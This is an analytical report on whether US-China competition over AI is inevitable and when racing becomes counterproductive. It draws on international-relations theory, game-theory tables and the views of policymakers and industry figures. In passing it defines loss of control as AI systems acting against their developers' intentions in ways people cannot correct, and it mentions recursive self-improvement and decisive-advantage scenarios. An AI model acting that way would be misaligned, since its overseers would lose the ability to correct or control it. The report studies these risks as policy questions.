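# Competition between states over AI: whether it is inevitable and when it becomes counterproductive

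## What the dispute is about and the concepts it uses

Governments, above all those of the United States and China, are competing to lead in artificial intelligence (AI), which they regard as a source of national power. They compete through public funding, military programmes and limits on the export of advanced chips, and the competition affects how strictly they regulate AI companies at home. Scholars and officials disagree about whether this rivalry results from the structure of the international system or from choices that governments could make differently. They also disagree about when competing leaves a state worse off than holding back would.

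In practice, governments face the narrower question of whether a state can safely develop AI more slowly than its rival. A 2026 podcast episode from Brookings, a Washington research institute, has the question in its title, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. President Donald Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives, then ruled out a moratorium on AI development. According to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he said the country would lose its edge,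 with serious consequences for national security.

Senior Chinese figures have argued much the same. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong in December that "development is paramount," according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

Amodei himself accepts part of the premise, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian rivals allows. Applying that rule requires a measure of the lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer from anyone. Qian argues that this is partly because people who speak of the lead have several different contests in mind.

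### Three contests under one word

In military AI, states compete to build the technology into weapons, intelligence work and command, while in economic adoption they compete to spread it through factories, offices and public services. Another contest is to be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all of them.

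In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre divide the competition more finely, into five races. They add a contest over whose chips, data centres and standards the rest of the world will use, and a "race to the bottom" on safety, which they want the United States and China to avoid. They judge that the United States has a narrow lead in the race to AGI and a less secure position elsewhere. The Pentagon buys slowly and often lacks early access to the newest models, while China leads the world in installing industrial robots.

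Winning means something different in each contest. Military strength is relative, so a better Chinese targeting system is a loss for the United States even if American systems have improved too. Productivity gains, such as more efficient factories, mostly benefit a country whether or not its rival makes similar gains, though wealth eventually pays for armies. Being first has special value mainly in the contest for AGI or ASI, and only if the leader can keep what it gains.

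When people treat the contests as one, they mistake an advantage in one for an advantage in another. Qian gives the example of electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, and commentators cite this as a reason it will win "the AI race". Cheap power helps China run less efficient chips, but it does not supply the advanced chips that China lacks. China therefore could not use its spare power to build leading models even if the United States slowed down at the frontier.

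An arms race is a military build-up in which rivals arm unusually fast in response to each other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon system. Many prefer "technology race", meaning a contest to develop or adopt something with both civilian and military uses, and accept that it can include an arms race in military AI. Politicians use the word "race" less carefully. *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, criticises the Trump administration's action plan for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. Describing AI competition this way is known as race framing.

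### What "inevitable" and "counterproductive" mean

*Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017) put that question to AI researchers before the present rivalry, when the worry was autonomous weapons. Bart Selman of Cornell University replied that whether such a race can be avoided is a separate question from whether it should be, and perhaps a much harder one. Dan Weld of the University of Washington pointed out that a race needs two sides, and that each can blame the other while claiming only to be making its own weapons more accurate.

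Calling competition between states over AI "inevitable" can mean three different things. The weakest claim is that states will compete over AI at all, which few people deny because AI has military and commercial value. A stronger claim is that states will compete at full speed, because any state that slows down will fall behind. The strongest is that states will accept no limits on what they build or how they use it.

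Evidence for the weakest claim gives little support to the other two. Some leading developers have already slowed down. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model work on the next one, and that it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that slowing down put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. These delays are small and voluntary, and the companies can end them. They show that the pace of development can vary, but they are very little evidence of whether a government would hold back for years with a rival state close behind.

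Even the officials who most want to win do not reject limits outright. Trump spoke of winning, but said in the same remarks that "we can put guardrails". Johnson wanted some safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away". He rejected a transnational regulator but expected Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to "make commitments to one another". Gao would restrict systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. These statements suggest that states will accept some limits, but none of the three named a limit that would require his country to give up much, so it remains unclear whether states will accept enough.

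In this report, competition is counterproductive when it leaves a state worse off, by its own aims, than restraint that was available to it. Those aims may be security, prosperity or the survival of a political system. A state can always slow down alone, but mutual restraint is available only if its rival would agree to it and keep the agreement. Racing can therefore do a state serious harm without being counterproductive, because falling behind may harm it more.

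A race can harm the world without being counterproductive for the state that wins it. The winner might become richer and safer while poorer countries lose work and influence, which would be bad and would give outsiders a reason to object. Loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways that people can no longer correct, would be counterproductive as well as harmful to others, because it would also hurt the state that built the systems.

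### Anarchy, the security dilemma and decisive advantage

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the lack of an authority above states that can enforce their agreements or protect them, rather than disorder. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) argues that, under anarchy, a policy of cooperation that benefits everyone if others cooperate may bring disaster if they do not. States know this and protect themselves, and they can all end up "worse off than they could be" even when all of them would be content to keep things as they are. A peaceful government also cannot bind its successors, so trust in its present leaders gives other states only limited assurance.

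A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Jervis gives the example of Britain, which needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but could use the same fleet to raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany built up its navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary complained that German naval superiority would expose Britain to conquest, whereas no British naval victory could lead to the conquest of Germany. Jervis considered him half right, because the Germans knew that their colonies and trade were vulnerable to the British fleet, whatever Britain intended.

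AI creates more uncertainty for governments than ships did. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, Meserole (2018) distinguishes uncertainty about how a rival will use a new technology from uncertainty about how powerful it will become. In the 1930s, governments knew roughly what tanks and aircraft could do but were surprised by how Germany combined them. With AI, they are unsure about both its use and its power, and a prudent planner who cannot rule out a large threat will prepare for one.

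Even a proposal for restraint can look threatening to the other side. Four days after Amodei's essay, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* published an article by Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, in which Chinese experts said that American advocates of slowing down and their opponents shared the goal of containing China. State media are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe, but the suspicion had some basis. Amodei's plan includes keeping the democracies' lead as large as possible to make room for a slowdown, which could look to Beijing like a plan to keep China behind.

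How much a state has to fear from coming second depends heavily on whether AI can give a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on its rivals. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that this idea rests on doubtful assumptions, including that the race has a clear finish line and that denying China chips can preserve the U.S. lead. It cites the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years, as a historical comparison. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* adds that dominance would require a breakthrough that the leader could keep others from copying, and says that either side is unlikely to get one.

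The main reply is that AI might begin to improve itself faster than rivals can copy it, in which case a lead of months could be enough to stay ahead. AI Frontiers reports growing scepticism about that scenario among researchers. That scepticism now looks somewhat dated, since the panellists in Hong Kong reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human involvement. This is still some way from giving anyone a lead that rivals cannot close.

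### Three games

A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built and Russia did not, Britain would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia alone built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would already be spent. The memorandum recommended building. As Jervis notes, it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, and this omission biased the memorandum towards building.

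Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps avoid that mistake by setting out every combination of choices. In the tables below, states A and B each choose whether to restrain themselves or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst. A rational state here picks the option that gives it the higher payoff, given what it expects the other to do.

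In the prisoner's dilemma, each state would most like to race while the other holds back.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B holds back, state A gets 3 by also holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A in either case, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 when they could each have had 3. This happens even without any misunderstanding, and a promise to hold back doesn't change it unless something penalizes breaking it. Slowing down alone would only reduce A's payoff from 2 to 1, so racing is counterproductive here only if the two states could make an agreement that B would keep.

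Repeated interaction can make cooperation possible. Jervis observes that racing is the only rational choice when the states play once, but not when play continues indefinitely, because each can then respond to what the other does. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, stresses that this works only if states can tell cooperation from defection. A contest for a decisive advantage would resemble a single play, because the loser might have no later chance to retaliate.

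The trust dilemma, which game theorists call the stag hunt, differs only in that each state's first choice is mutual restraint. Jervis takes the story of the hunt from Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing.

| Trust dilemma (stag hunt) | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
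| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. A does best to hold back if B does (4 against 3) and to race if B races (2 against 1). Suppose the numbers measure how much A values each outcome, and *p* is the probability that B holds back. Restraint is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half. If being left behind were a catastrophe worth −1 instead of 1, A would need to be more than 75 per cent sure that B would hold back. Two states that both want restraint can therefore race out of fear alone, and voicing suspicion makes that fear more reasonable on both sides. Good verification, the means of checking that others keep an agreement, could be enough to stop them from racing.

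Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* points out that its ranking of outcomes is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, except that the last two are reversed, so the worst outcome is that neither gives way.

| Chicken | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
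| **A races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

This table fits AI if an unrestrained race would probably end in loss of control and both governments think that worse than coming second. A's best move is the opposite of B's. If B restrains itself, A does better by racing (4 against 3), and if B is certain to race, A does better by holding back (2 against 1). Restraint can therefore be A's best move even without an agreement, which is never true in a single play of the prisoner's dilemma. But each side also has a reason to look as if it will never yield, and if both do so, they may both end up racing, which is the worst outcome for each. Verification alone doesn't help, because proof that B has stopped gives A a reason to race.

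The tables simplify a good deal. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict under anarchy, and that studying how agreements are enforced requires better ones. Restraint also comes in degrees, such as a waiting period of 14 or 90 days. And a government might prefer racing even to mutual restraint, perhaps because it expects to win or thinks the dangers are exaggerated. Game theorists call this deadlock, and reassurance would not resolve it.

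The debate has four main positions. The first is that rivalry over AI is built into a system of states without a common authority, so governments can at most moderate it. The second is that a country should race and win. Anthropic, for example, writes, "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development," though its chief executive also asks for a slower pace. The third is that the race is largely a story that could become self-fulfilling. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used that story to promote their own policy agenda. The fourth is that a race to superintelligence defeats itself, because the winner would gain a system it could not control. People who hold these positions disagree about which payoffs governments face, whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States and China are pursuing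 the same thing, how much a race reduces safety, and whether either government could trust or verify the other's restraint.

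## The view that rivalry over AI is built into the state system

Realism, a school of international relations theory, explains what states do mainly by their pursuit of power and security. Realists can expect a race over AI without assuming that any leader is greedy or foolish. In their view, each government must protect its own country because nobody else will, and a government that leaves a powerful technology to its rival risks its country's survival.

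### From anarchy to a race

Earlier realists, such as Hans Morgenthau, emphasized leaders' prudence and the limits of what they can know. Kenneth Waltz focused instead on the structure in which all leaders have to act, as Defense.info's *Realism in an Age of Uncertainty* recounts. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he defined that structure by anarchy and the distribution of capabilities. E-International Relations' *Dissecting the Realist Argument for Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* explains this distribution as the number of great powers. Anarchy is constant, while the distribution of capabilities changes over time.

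According to Slenzok, in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, Waltz wanted to explain world politics as economists explain markets, by the pressures on the participants rather than by what goes on inside them. A firm that ignores its costs will fail, whether or not it is greedy, and the survivors will be firms that copied whatever worked. Waltz expected states to copy the military methods of their strongest rivals for the same reason.

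John Mearsheimer gave the argument its most pessimistic form in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He assumed that states live under anarchy, that every great power has some ability to attack others, that no state can be certain what another intends, that states want above all to survive, and that they think rationally about how to do so. Such a state might be attacked and has nobody to call for help, so it must rely on itself, which realists call self-help. It is safest when it is much stronger than any state that might attack it. Even a peaceful state will therefore seek power, and its rivals can't tell it apart from an aggressive one.

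Waltz and Mearsheimer disagree about how much power is enough. Defensive realists, who follow Waltz, think states mostly want to preserve the existing balance, partly because a state that grows too strong leads others to ally against it. Mearsheimer, an offensive realist, argues that no state can know how much power will keep it safe in twenty years, so each should gain as much as it reasonably can. In *Mearsheimer's World*, Snyder called offensive realism "a major theoretical advance" but disagreed with its pessimism about how states behave. A defensive realist might be content with rough equality in AI, while an offensive realist would want a lead and would then try to extend it.

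Neither book is about AI, but their reasoning about power extends easily to any technology that shifts it. Suppose a research agreement would make the United States 5 per cent stronger and China 8 per cent stronger. Both would gain, yet a realist in Washington might refuse because China could later use the difference against the United States. According to *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), this concern with relative gains is why conventional realists expect little substantive cooperation between states and regard international organisations as reflections of underlying power.

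*Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* (Tinnirello, 2019) applies Mearsheimer's theory to AI. It begins with proposals that AI should serve good human values, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. Under realist assumptions, such principles do little to constrain governments. A state that followed Bostrom's principle while its rival did not would give up a source of power without knowing how the rival would use that power.

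ASI would also increase what a state could gain from winning. Mearsheimer thought that no state could dominate the whole world, mainly because it is so hard to send armies across oceans, and that a great power could at most hope to dominate its own region. A state with ASI might not face that limit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites Tinnirello for the point that a decisive advantage from ASI could turn anarchy into hierarchy. The winner would then no longer need to fear rivals, and the losers would depend on its goodwill.

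### Why AI is harder to restrain than missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union were able to limit their missiles partly because satellites could count missile silos, which have only one purpose. AI systems have many uses, and satellites cannot count them.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe discuss the first difference in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. They place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its military and civilian uses are closely integrated and often work in the same way. The same model can look for flaws in a bank's software or in a power grid. Inspectors checking for military AI would therefore have to see a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones, and few governments would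 let a rival do that.

AI also "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and existing measures of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about which is ahead. In a crisis, each might believe it would win. One might even enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems.

The third difficulty is that nobody can predict how fast AI will improve. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the period before AGI is the most dangerous, when states know little about what their rivals have or intend. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable than a slow one. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed itself is the danger, because it encourages companies and countries to cut corners. Realism gives a reason to doubt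 that the transparency Kreps describes would last, since the leading state may want to hide how it got ahead and the trailing state may want to hide its weakness.

Governments can make this uncertainty worse by protecting themselves. Meserole pointed out in 2018 that open markets provide information about AI, because companies reveal what their products can do when they sell them. Strict export controls and separate supply chains would make each country less dependent on the other, but each would also know less about the other's AI capabilities.

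### Ferguson's two races

*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a June 2026 paper by the historian Ferguson, describes two "barely controlled" races, one between about five AI companies and the other between the United States and China. Ferguson argues that regulation restrains neither race, so the only limits are financial and physical, such as the supply of capital, electricity, advanced chips and skilled engineers.

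Ferguson considers the race between states the more dangerous of the two. China is behind in advanced chips and in the performance of its best models, though not in generating electricity or building data centres quickly. The declared aim of the United States is "global AI dominance". Ferguson therefore considers China's insecurity rational. He gives the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months. Ferguson reasons that the United States would have a means of attack that China lacked for at least six months, and he too compares this to the American nuclear monopoly.

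Ferguson fears that China might act before the United States can use its advantage. China could do so without invading Taiwan, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and challenging the United States to resist. China's aim would be to gain control of TSMC, whose factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. Ferguson believes such a crisis is much closer than most experts assume.

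His evidence for this is thin. He infers the fears of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, mainly from China's position, and Chen Yixin, the Chinese security chief he quotes, wrote only about preventing risks from frontier technologies and protecting strategic assets. The nuclear comparison also gives him little support, since the Soviet Union responded to the American monopoly by building its own bomb rather than starting a war.

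Ferguson's diagnosis is close to that of the structural realists, but he does not conclude that the race has to continue. He wants an arms control agreement that covers AI, and he wants the United States and China to work together to stop the spread of models as capable as Mythos. The Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, but he thinks China needs to discuss them now because it is behind and exposed. A realist could instead conclude that a country in second place will resist any agreement that might keep it there.

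The race between companies is harder to explain by anarchy. The US government has authority over American AI companies and could set the same rules for all of them, as it did for securities dealers after the crash of 1929. Ferguson writes that it has consciously decided not to. In May 2026, President Trump postponed an order that would have set up a voluntary review of new models, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a weaker version in June. Rivalry with China was part of his reason, but a different president facing the same rival could have judged that a review was worth a short delay.

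### Jervis's two variables and four worlds

After describing how anarchy and the security dilemma push states into conflict, Jervis asks, "why are we not all dead?" Part of his answer is that a state can usually survive holding back while a rival arms, so it can wait to see what the rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of disturbances in Europe because it was an island, while Austria, with strong powers on every side, could not.

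In the early Cold War, Americans disagreed about whether they needed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, known as "the super". Supporters warned, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Opponents thought that the country could survive a Soviet lead. Both groups faced the same rival in the same anarchic state system, but they disagreed about how dangerous it would be to come second.

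Jervis then introduces two variables that make the security dilemma more or less severe. The first is the offence-defence balance. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. One test is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Another is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have.

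The second variable is whether other states can tell defensive postures from offensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can arm itself without alarming anyone. Fortifications seem to be the clearest example of a defensive posture, and the United States once refused to discuss limits on its defences in Hawaii because they posed no threat to Japan. But Germany claimed in 1932 that French forts were offensive. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

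| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | World 1: doubly dangerous. Arming for safety looks like preparing to attack, and waiting is risky. | World 2: the security dilemma exists but is milder. States with modest aims may find policies that suit both. |
| **Postures can be told apart** | World 3: no security dilemma, but aggression is possible. A rival's choice of weapons gives warning. | World 4: doubly safe. States can protect themselves without threatening others. |

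Jervis thought World 2 best matched most of history. European governments in 1914 believed they lived in World 1, so they hurried to attack, and then found that trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Nuclear weapons partly reverse the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". Missiles that can survive an attack and strike back are defensive, because they deter attack without allowing their owner to disarm anyone. Defences that protect the population can be offensive, because their owner could strike without fear of retaliation.

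Most military AI belongs in the top row of the table. A system that finds targets for a defending army can also find them for an invading one, and once a model has found a software flaw, most of the work of repairing or exploiting it is done. Whether offence has the advantage varies by field. In cyber conflict it probably does for now, which places AI for cyber conflict in World 1. Ferguson quotes the analyst Naveen Krishnan, who points out that an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to find and patch all of them. Ferguson accepts that the balance may later shift back towards defence.

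The nuclear balance looks more stable. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even AGI would not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or build a perfect defence. The attacker could never test such a complicated operation in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and find other ways to deliver them. If he is right, AI leaves the United States and China in something like World 2, with an expensive rivalry that neither can use to destroy the other. Rendall and colleagues report the opposite worry, that AI might locate submarines and mobile launchers, which would move both countries towards World 1. Fearon's case seems the stronger of the two for current AI, but it is weaker for ASI, whose abilities nobody can estimate with confidence.

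ASI that gave a decisive advantage would be an extreme case of World 1, since the loser could lose its sovereignty, which Jervis considers the worst consequence of being exploited. An article from the Lowy Institute calls the present situation a "suicide region", in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but fear the other's success more. It argues that ignoring the risk is rational because only the winner gets the prize, while everyone shares the risk of extinction. This doesn't follow, because a state that is destroyed loses everything, however many others are destroyed with it. Racing is rational only if leaders think defeat would be about as bad as destruction, or think the risk is small enough to accept, and neither judgment is determined by anarchy.

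Leaders' beliefs about the balance may affect their choices more than the true balance does, as they did in 1914. Karl Mueller makes this point about AGI in the same collection as Fearon, noting that a state might attack because it believes its rival is about to gain the power to disarm it, even if no such power is possible. Vaynman and Volpe's proposal addresses Jervis's other variable. They want leading states and companies to agree on distinct hardware, watermarks or safety rules that would make military AI recognisable. If that worked, it would move military AI from the top row of the table to the bottom one.

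### Whether restraint can be self-help

Charles Glaser, in "Realists as Optimists" (1994), accepted the realists' premises about anarchy and self-interest but argued that they had drawn the wrong conclusion. A state that enters an arms race may lose it, or may win and then face a more frightened and dangerous rival, while a state that signs an agreement risks being cheated. A state that cares only about its own security should compare these risks, and sometimes restraint will be the safer choice. It can also show that its aims are limited by doing things an aggressor would not, such as giving up weapons useful mainly for attack.

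In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Glaser added that the appeal of cooperation and competition varies even though anarchy is constant. Anarchy therefore can't by itself explain why states race at some times and reach agreements at others. Ferguson's argument has the same form. He advises the United States to restrain itself for its own sake, because a frightened China might move against Taiwan.

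Mearsheimer answers that a costly signal may show what a government wants today but not what its successors will want, and that a state that misjudges may not get a second chance. For AI, the strength of this answer depends on timing. Suppose a country breaking an agreement would need six months to gain a decisive lead. Glaser's comparison favours restraint if the country's rival would discover the violation in one month and could catch up in three, but it favours racing if discovery would take a year. Missile treaties were easier to accept because it took years to build enough extra missiles to matter.

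Self-help can also mean stopping a rival instead of outrunning it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence in which states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate through AI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over what would look like harmless activity in a nuclear-armed country, though they add that this might change if the rival's AI were plainly improving itself very quickly. If the threat were credible, however, a cautious realist might slow down for fear of attack.

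Alexander Wendt made a more basic objection in "Anarchy is what states make of it" (1992). He argued that states learn self-help from how they treat one another, and that anarchy alone doesn't produce it. Two strangers with no authority above them have no reason to assume they are enemies, and what they come to expect of each other depends on how each then acts. Wendt pointed out that British missiles had a different significance for the United States than Soviet missiles, though both could destroy American cities. Similarly, American officials worry far more about a powerful Chinese model than they would about an equally powerful British one.

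Realists reply that Britain and the United States are allies because they have had common enemies, and that alliances end. Mearsheimer also complained that theories like Wendt's do not explain why states' ideas about one another change when they do. *Constructivist critique of Mearsheimer's concept of anarchy* (Ramírez and Vidal, 2019) argues that offensive realism seemed to fit the Cold War but no longer fitted the world thirty years after the Soviet collapse. That judgement looks premature given the rivalry between the United States and China.

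Wendt's argument holds despite this, because the hostility states have learned is still real. He accepted that once two states distrust each other, each one's precautions confirm the other's suspicions. An American president who agreed with him would still have to treat China as a possible threat for now. Wendt differs from Mearsheimer in thinking that different conduct, kept up for long enough, could make the two countries less hostile.

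### What follows for the claim of inevitability

The structural argument is convincing for the weakest sense of "inevitable". States will compete over AI as long as it affects how strong they are and no authority can protect them from one another. Better leaders or friendlier rhetoric will not end that competition, but it need not lead to war. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an online essay, considers a hegemon and a challenger that both seek AGI and want as much relative power as possible, as Mearsheimer assumes states do. It concludes that AGI would not greatly raise the chance of conflict if it did what its developers wanted.

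Full-speed racing, the second sense, follows only if coming second would also be disastrous, cheating would be hard to detect in time, and a lead would last long enough to be decisive. RAND researchers have used the prisoner's dilemma to model the race to AGI. The three conditions might hold for ASI, but governments show little sign of believing that they hold now. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, allowing Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions, and that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. A government that thought a lead of months would be decisive would be unlikely to let its rival buy chips that could help it catch up.

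A realist could answer that these are mistakes that will harm the United States. Waltz claimed only that states which respond badly to the pressures on them tend to suffer, not that every state responds wisely. But this answer turns a prediction about what states will do into advice about what they should do. Jervis similarly notes, in an article on arms control, that a theory based on anarchy does not specify exactly when or where armed conflict will happen. Such a theory also does not specify how fast a government will build AI.

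The strongest sense of inevitability, that states will accept no limits at all, does not follow from realism, and realists themselves expect some limits. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals while each still regarded the other as its main enemy, and Mearsheimer accepts that rivals sometimes cooperate when it suits both. His theory suggests that each side will look for limits that hurt its rival more than itself. An agreement to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions should therefore be much easier to reach than one that would stop the country in second place from catching up.

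## The view that a country should race and win

People who want their country to win the AI race mostly agree that moving fast is dangerous, but they argue that a rival's victory would be worse. They also argue that only a country far ahead can slow down without being overtaken when the work becomes risky, so a government that wants to be cautious later should move fast now.

### Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead"

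Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known version of this case in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He starts with military power, where he expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of tireless scientists and fit a century of progress into less than a decade. His example of a technological lead is the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead beat Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He thinks it would work even against a nuclear power, because AI could find hidden submarines and robot factories could build thousands of missile interceptors. Iraq had no nuclear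 weapons, so the example doesn't support his claim about nuclear powers, which Fearon disputes.

Aschenbrenner fears a dictator with this power. Past dictators had to worry about coups and revolts, but robot police would obey without question, and a regime that controlled them might never fall. He admits that he does not know what China's leaders intend and that they might behave responsibly, but he would rather not depend on that.

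He also thinks China could catch up. In his view, its factories could already make good enough AI chips, though at two to three times the cost for the same performance. In ten years, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could steal the research ideas it lacked.

Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty "fanciful", at least until one side has clearly won. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a cheat who secretly built more would have gained little. With AI, he argues, a few months of secret work could be enough for a cheat to win outright. He therefore wants the United States to win first and negotiate afterwards. Once China saw that it was going to lose, Washington would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return,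 China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

His case against treaties and his case for racing both depend on the belief that a lead of months could be decisive.

Aschenbrenner has since founded an investment fund, named after the essays, that bets on the growth of AI. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) quotes him telling an interviewer that the stakes include "whether liberal democracy survives, whether the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] survives".

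### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei proposed a similar strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking machines away from its adversaries. It would use its lead to become militarily stronger than them, and would offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported the coalition. As more countries joined, even its main opponents might decide they would be better off accepting the same offer than continuing to compete.

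Aschenbrenner and Amodei disagree about what would hold China back. Aschenbrenner thought that power and construction would limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and that this would favour China. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to the best American ones, Amodei argued that China's ability to match the United States would depend on whether it could get millions of advanced chips. Amodei's view has held up better so far, since chips are still what China lacks.

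In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei connected the chip controls to safety, arguing that denying autocracies chips for a few years would give democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully and still finish first. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. Amodei's September 2026 call for a slower pace is also consistent with the essay.

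### The argument in Washington

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made its leading recommendation that Congress fund a programme to race to AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The original was a secret state programme that built the first atomic bomb, whereas the Commission mainly wanted to pay private companies to go faster. The government would give AI, cloud and data centre companies multi-year contracts, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority rating. The recommendation did not cover how to test an AGI or what the US should do with a lead.

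The White House published a plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. It listed more than 90 federal actions, grouped under innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. Most of them would remove regulations, speed up permits for data centres or help American companies sell chips and models to friendly countries. The plan also called for research into how AI models work and for tests of whether they could help someone attack the country.

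Here winning means that the rest of the world builds on American technology, which is a different aim from reaching superintelligence first. The two aims lead to different policies on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The White House encouraged companies to release them, which helps spread American technology. But Chinese laboratories can download them too, and Aschenbrenner wanted to restrict access to such models.

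President Trump talks about winning but doesn't make the safety argument for it. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that in Ireland in September 2026, he blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026) covers his remarks on the following day. That month he also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference, and told him that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Before meeting Xi later in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

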